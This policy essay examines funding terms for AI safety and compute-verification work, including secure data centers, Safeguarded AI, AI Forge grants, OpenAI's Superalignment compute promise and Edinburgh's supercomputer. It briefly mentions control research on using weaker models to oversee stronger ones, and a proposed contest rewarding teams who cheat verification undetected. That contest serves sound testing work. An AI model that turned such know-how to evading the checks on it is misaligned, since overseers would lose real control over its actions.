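Some investments are hard to classify because whether they are indivisible depends on their intended use. One is a secure data center that protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from thieves who could copy them and run the model. The Institute for Progress cites estimates by the research organization RAND of $37 million to $50 million for a small proof-of-concept facility and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. These figures cover security against theft but not the joint inspections that a neutral verification center would need.

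The small facility would be a useful segment, because researchers could test a few dangerous models in it even if nobody built the large one. A half-secured facility is less clearly useful, because its value depends on the attacker. It may keep out ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service will look for whatever protection is missing.

Hardware for testing verification devices is easier to divide. One team can begin with one server, and engineers can try more realistic work with each additional rack. The Institute for Progress also proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would be useful even if it ended early, since designers would learn something to fix from every successful trick.

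Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to apply this approach to AI. Under the original plan, engineers would need a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system works, a precise statement of what must not happen there, and a proof that the system's actions stay within those limits.

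For an AI system that helps run a power grid, no one gets a guarantee until all three are in place. A proof based on a model that leaves out half the grid does not show that the grid is safe. But engineers could finish the work for one grid without doing it for hospitals or aircraft, and they can also use the tools for writing and checking proofs to find errors in ordinary software. Safeguarded AI is therefore indivisible only within each application, and its value if stopped early depends on whether researchers have completed at least one application.

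### Grants, evaluations and training

Most current public spending on AI safety research is more divisible. In the United States, for example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, run a program called AI Forge, working closely with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists three subjects: understanding how AI models reach their outputs, keeping them under human control, and making them resistant to attack.

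Universities compete for 12-month awards. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives the first-round budget limit as $1.5 million per project, including overhead. An earlier DARPA request for information had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more. New rounds should come about every six months, and unsuccessful teams may revise their ideas and reapply. In late August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

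If the agencies ended AI Forge after two rounds, the completed projects would keep their value, because researchers have to use permissive open-source licensing and others could continue from their results. Individual projects may still be too short for their aims. DARPA's *AI Forge* research agenda sets 15 challenges, one of which calls for a broadly applicable science of what causes a model's behavior. A team cannot finish that in a year, though it can publish a method that works on some models.

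AI Forge's three subjects do not include checking how another country uses its chips. The Institute for Progress recommends a separate DARPA program for that, aimed at complete prototypes. An award of $1.5 million would cover about 4 percent of RAND's lowest estimate for a small secure facility, so grants of this size suit research on components better than construction.

Verification research can be divisible even if the final system is not. Harack and colleagues note that governments funded technical work on checking nuclear weapons for many years before they relied on it in major agreements such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The research remained available while the politics changed. A network of half-installed devices, by contrast, would need maintenance and could become obsolete in the meantime.

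Model evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behavior, are also divisible. A finished test of one model can inform a decision about releasing it, even if the evaluators never test another. The results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models. An evaluation institute therefore needs steady funding, but a gap in that funding would not destroy the value its past work had already provided.

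CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Congress funds by yearly appropriation. The $84 million a year and the $50 million to $100 million recommended by the America First Policy Institute are both proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government started in 2023 with £100 million. The 2025 Spending Review planned its parent department's day-to-day budget through fiscal 2028–29, which gives the institute a longer funding outlook than CAISI has, although ministers can move money within the department.

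Private money comes mainly from philanthropy and AI companies. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), one of the largest philanthropic funders in the field, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Such a funder can support many separate projects and renew the ones that go well.

Staff training may be the easiest investment to divide. If only about 50 people work on technical verification, training ten more would enlarge the field by a fifth, and those ten could contribute even if the course then closed. Researchers disagree about how much partial progress of any of these kinds improves safety.

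### The investments compared

In the table, "proposed" means that the cited plans do not identify a funder who has committed to the work.

| Investment | What must be complete before it works | Stated time and cost | Value of a partial result | Present funder and length of promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely indivisible** | | | | |
| Verification hardware across data centers | Devices at most important sites, inspections and a neutral center | About 1 year for a few sites, 1 to 3 years for wider coverage; cost not stated | Some delay for violators, tested designs | Proposed |
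| Mutually verified data center | The building, its security and both sides' inspections | Could start now; cost not stated | Reusable servers, knowledge of whether it can work | Proposed |
| **Uncertain** | | | | |
| Secure data center | Protection against the expected attacker | $37–50 million for a small one, $277–345 million for a large one | Protection against weaker attackers | Proposed |
| Formal verification (Safeguarded AI) | Model, requirement and proof for one application | £59 million at launch | Proof tools with other uses | ARIA; a multi-year program |
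| **Likely divisible** | | | | |
| Hardware for testing verification devices | One working server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per server, tens of millions for an ideal cluster | Experiments in proportion to the hardware | Proposed, with equipment from industry |
| AI Forge grants | One research project | 12 months, up to $1.5 million each in the first round | Published methods and software | DARPA and NSF; 12 months per award |
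| Private research grants | One research project | About $40 million in one 2025 call | Published methods and software | Coefficient Giving and others; varies by grant |
| American model evaluations | Staff, and access to one model | $84 million a year proposed for all of CAISI | Results for the models already tested | Congress; one year at a time |
| British model evaluations | Staff, and access to one model | £100 million for the original taskforce | Results for the models already tested | British government; departmental plans through 2028–29 |
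| Staff training | One person's course | Not stated | Each trained person | Governments, companies and philanthropies; varies |

The two investments most like the collider have no committed funder in these plans. The Institute for Progress says that no organization has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. American public money for AI safety mostly comes in one-year amounts. That works reasonably well for a grant or an evaluation, but lawmakers would have to approve funding for a neutral data center several years in a row before the center could check anything.

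## Funding terms for multi-year AI safety and verification work

A neutral data center that depended on yearly appropriations would face the collider's problem on a smaller scale. This alone does not justify promising it money for several years at a time, because AI differs from particle physics in ways that affect the choice.

People who propose large public AI projects usually compare them with public projects in other fields. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links the phrase "CERN for AI" to CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. An article in Lawfare proposed the Apollo program as a better model.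 In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage says he thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has written a detailed plan for one.

None of those models was a canceled project, so they are poor guides to why projects get canceled. A search found nobody applying the Super Collider's history to AI safety funding, so the comparison here is an original, untested inference.

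### Reasons to commit for several years

Some of the hardware would take much longer to develop than one appropriation lasts. In their summary table, Harack and colleagues say that countries could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies, they answer "no" for today and only "maybe" after the same five years. A manufacturer of special-purpose devices has to pay for design and tooling before it delivers anything, and may not do so for a customer whose funding runs out in September.

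Specialists may be harder to replace than equipment. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one particle physicist said a decade after Congress canceled the collider that graduate students were "staying away in droves" and established researchers were moving to other subjects. That is one person's impression, and the field had other troubles. But technical AI verification has barely 50 people, so it would lose a tenth of its workforce if five took other jobs during a funding gap.

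Foreign partners also need to know that the work will continue. Japan held back from the collider partly because it doubted American support, and a verification partner would be risking more than money. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A Chinese official would find it hard to justify opening data centers to inspection if the American side of the system might lose its funding within a year. A multi-year appropriation would reduce that doubt but not remove it, because Congress could still take the money back.

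### Reasons to keep the promise short

The collider's designers knew what they were trying to build. They changed the magnets and the injection energy, but the goal stayed at 40 TeV. The Institute for Progress describes four quite different ways to check how someone uses AI chips:

- meters that infer the type of work from signals such as power draw
- secure mechanisms inside the chips
- spot checks that run a small sample of the work again
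- a trusted AI system that inspects secret records, reports only whether the agreement was kept, and then has its memory wiped

None of these is mature, and the institute recommends pursuing several in parallel. A funder who committed five years of money to one of them now would have little evidence for choosing it over the others.

AI also changes within a single budget cycle. Jake Taylor, who set up the federal office now called CAISI, says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that companies release frontier models every six months. If the President sends Congress a request in February 2027, the money would pay for work until the end of September 2028, about 20 months later. Three generations of models could appear in that time. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defense double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would be sixteen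 times greater after 20 months.

This counts against a fixed five-year design, but it doesn't favor yearly appropriations, which are also too slow to keep up with the technology. A manager who can move money between tasks mid-year can react sooner than a committee that meets once a year.

Britain's Safeguarded AI program started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Nora Ammann, describes two changes of course. AI had advanced faster than the agency expected, so the agency moved £18 million, about 30 percent of the launch budget, from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal verification. The program had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeeper" systems that verify its actions first. It now considers timely international agreement less likely and aims to make society more resilient.

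The agency had committed to a period of work without committing to the original design. But a program that is allowed to revise its goal is hard to hold to account, and Ammann is describing her own program. Outsiders will be better able to judge the change once the tools exist.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company set a four-year goal and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute means time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

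Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work in reporting that it had never received anything close to that share. The team's chips were allocated from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company disbanded the team of about 25.

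The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four years would have included about sixteen quarterly reviews, whereas Congress voted on the collider's funding once a year.

The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. These readings differ greatly if the company is growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. It would then have 1,500 unit-years over the four years.

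| Reading of the promise | Unit-years for the team | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 80 | 5.3 percent |
| 5 units in every year | 20 | 1.3 percent |

The growth rate is invented, but both readings fit the announcement's wording, and neither gives the team a fifth of the company's computing power over the period.

Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more chips. He voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after the attempt failed. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the beginning. On either account, the team's resources depended on its standing with the managers who had made the promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

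OpenAI has a partial defense. It warned in its announcement that research priorities would change, and Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said they wanted more emphasis on testing models under development. A company can reasonably abandon research that looks less promising than it did. But a later change in priorities would not explain a shortage that existed from the start.

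The work was fairly divisible, which limited the loss. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and other researchers could build on them. One source said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including cofounder John Schulman, had left OpenAI by August 2024, though they may have had reasons other than the shortage.

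### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, designed to do at least a billion billion calculations per second. A Labour government took office the following July and shelved the project in August, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power for AI. The responsible department said the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the budget, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. By then the university had spent £31 million on housing for the machine.

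The science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a House of Lords committee in November that he had cut nothing, because "the programme did not exist in the first place". Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports his complaint that nobody could show him a departmental document confirming the funding. In August, when the government shelved the project, the Conservatives said officials expected the department to underspend that year, according to BBC News. Both statements could be true, because an underspend in one year would not fund an £800 million machine built over several years.

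The Herald reports that another £300 million for the AI Research Resource continued as planned because that funding was already in place. The same ministers, facing the same shortage of money, dropped the part of the program that had only been promised. This suggests that an allocation protects a project better than an announcement does, although the comparison is imperfect because the government had already distributed the £300 million and could not easily have recovered it.

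In June 2025 the government revived the project. It promised "up to" £750 million in that year's Spending Review but left the size of the machine open until officials had considered value for money, according to the UK Government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Builders completed the frame of the new building in September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing center. LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing the building. EPCC's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026) says that the center was still buying the machine and expected service to begin in the first quarter of 2028, more than four years after the first announcement.

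The Edinburgh supercomputer project could restart after ten months more easily than the Texas collider could have, because EPCC was running the existing national supercomputer and so kept its specialists at work. The government could also buy a smaller machine if money was short, and a later purchase can include newer processors. A verification system might also gain from newer components, but not if the delay made it too late for the negotiations that needed it.

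OpenAI's managers controlled a share of computing power that they had never clearly defined, and British ministers announced a machine before the Treasury had found the money. Neither reversal involved a legislature refusing the next installment for a funded project. A one-year appropriation would have protected either project better during its first twelve months than the promise did.

### Where the comparison with the collider breaks down

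Many funders of AI safety are companies or foundations, which do not need both chambers of Congress to approve their spending. A foundation can come close to full funding by paying an entire four-year grant into a separate account on the first day. A company can move faster than Congress, but it can also reverse a funding decision without a public vote or an explanation, as OpenAI's team found.

Prizes are another way for private funders to commit money. The Institute for Progress proposes philanthropic prizes for solving well-defined verification problems, and a 2010 law already lets federal agencies run contests with private prize money. The funder pays only for success. But a team that works for two years without pay has to believe the money will still be there, so the funder should set it aside at the start.

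A second difference is that some of this work would cost much less than the collider. The top estimate for a full-scale secure data center, $345 million, is less than Congress gave the collider in fiscal 1992 alone, and a prototype cluster would cost far less. Congress could fund projects of this size in one appropriation without displacing much other spending. It might still choose not to, as it did with the $24 million bridge in Virginia. Nobody has published a cost estimate for verification hardware across all the relevant data centers.

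The work may be short of more than money. Riordan argued that the collider was beyond the management capacity of its field, and a field of 50 people could have trouble spending several hundred million dollars well. Taylor says his team at the federal safety office lacked funding and access to the leading AI companies, and a longer budget would have solved only the funding problem.

Delay also matters more, because a verification system, unlike the collider, could arrive too late to be useful. A four-year program that started in early 2027 would finish in early 2031, well after 2028, when some AI company leaders have suggested AI research could be fully automated. The Institute for Progress expects companies or governments may want agreements before the technology is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

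A late system could still be useful if an agreement lasted, because it could replace those weaker methods. But later funding cannot recover the time lost in a year without money, which is a reason to commit funding for several years. Because the timing is uncertain, funders should also be able to end a program early if its purpose disappears.

Finally, unlike a collider, a verification system has to withstand countries that want to cheat and will keep testing its devices for weaknesses. The Institute for Progress compares the problem to software security, where developers have to refine their safeguards continually. Funding therefore has to cover maintenance as well as construction, because a finished system that nobody maintains could lose its value within a few years.

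### A four-year example

A verification program that costs $25 million a year for four years and produces nothing useful until the end would need three renewals if it were funded yearly. If each renewal has an 85 percent chance of approval and the decisions are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent. If the funder instead provides two years' money at a time, the program needs only one renewal, at the midpoint, and the chance of finishing is 85 percent.

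| | Three yearly renewals | One review after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing | 61 percent | 85 percent |
| Average spending | $79.7 million | $92.5 million |
| Average spent on programs that never finish | $18.3 million | $7.5 million |
| Average spending per finished system | $130 million | $109 million |

The single review costs more on average, because more of the programs survive, but each finished system costs about $21 million less.

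The result depends on why funders refuse. Elections and budget squeezes can stop a program whatever its merits, and a program with fewer decision points is less exposed to them. But if funders refuse because of bad news about the work, two years of bad news might reach them together at the midpoint review. They might then approve only 61 percent of programs at that review, and having fewer decision points would no longer make a program more likely to finish.

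The single review also catches a failed design later. Suppose the finished system is worth *V* million dollars, and there is a probability *h* that the design becomes obsolete during the first year. Yearly reviews stop an obsolete program after one year, and the midpoint review stops it after two. If the design remains sound, the 85 percent odds apply as before. The single review then does better by, on average,

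(1 − *h*)(0.236*V* − 12.8) − 25*h*

The 0.236 is the gain in the chance of finishing, the 12.8 is the extra average spending on sound programs, and the 25 is the spending on an additional year of an obsolete program. For a system worth $200 million, the single review is better as long as *h* is below about 58 percent. When *h* is near 58 percent, the program is barely worth starting under either arrangement.

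All these figures are invented, and the formula leaves out obsolescence in later years. If the design became obsolete in the third year, the midpoint plan would again waste one more year's money than yearly reviews would. Still, in this example, yearly reviews create three chances to lose the funding, and they are justified only if rapid change in AI is very likely to make the design obsolete.

### Terms that fit

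The first term is to fund each useful segment in full and allocate the money before announcing the project. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, did something similar with four smaller computing centers. Its £76 million covers the machines and five years of expert service, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. Each center can serve researchers even if the others fail. A verification funder could do the same for a prototype cluster and then for a pilot data center, with each grant also covering the cost of hiring people to attack the system.

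The most important piece may have no useful smaller version. Rival governments need a neutral center they both trust, and a funder who buys only segments could pay for one pilot after another without ever building the center. Prototypes would better inform the decision to build it, but someone would eventually have to pay for the whole center at once.

Funders should also decide in advance which tests a project must pass to keep its funding. For a verification device, reviewers could check at the midpoint whether independent attackers had defeated it, how much it slowed ordinary AI work, and whether it fitted the data centers that companies were then building. Engineers could run such tests every few months. If funding could end between reviews only when the device failed a test, the funder could stop a bad design early without exposing a good one to every budget squeeze.

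The strongest objection is that the people who write the tests in 2027 may not know what will matter in 2029. A strict test of progress toward international agreement on gatekeepers might have ended Safeguarded AI just as its managers found what they considered a better use for its tools. Funders could allow changes to the tests if they publish the reasons before they see the results. That helps against honest mistakes, but less against a funder looking for an excuse to leave. One Congress also cannot stop the next from ignoring the tests.

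The third term is a complete published cost estimate. GAO found $1.2 billion of real costs outside the collider's baseline, and Kyle promised that his department's next computing plans would be "fully funded and fully costed". For a verification system, the estimate should include inspectors, security, replacement hardware and several years of operation. If a company promises computing power instead of money, it should state the amount for each year in units that outsiders can check. OpenAI's promise would have been much easier to judge with such figures.

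Nobody can yet give a reliable cost figure for a neutral data center because its basic security problems remain unsolved. An honest range might be so wide that funders would choose a rival project with a low and falsely precise estimate. The collider's early estimates showed that this can happen. The funder could ask for a firm price for the next segment only, and a range, with reasons, for everything after it. For the neutral data center, the next segment would be a prototype and a serious attempt to break into it, which would also show whether the rest can be priced.
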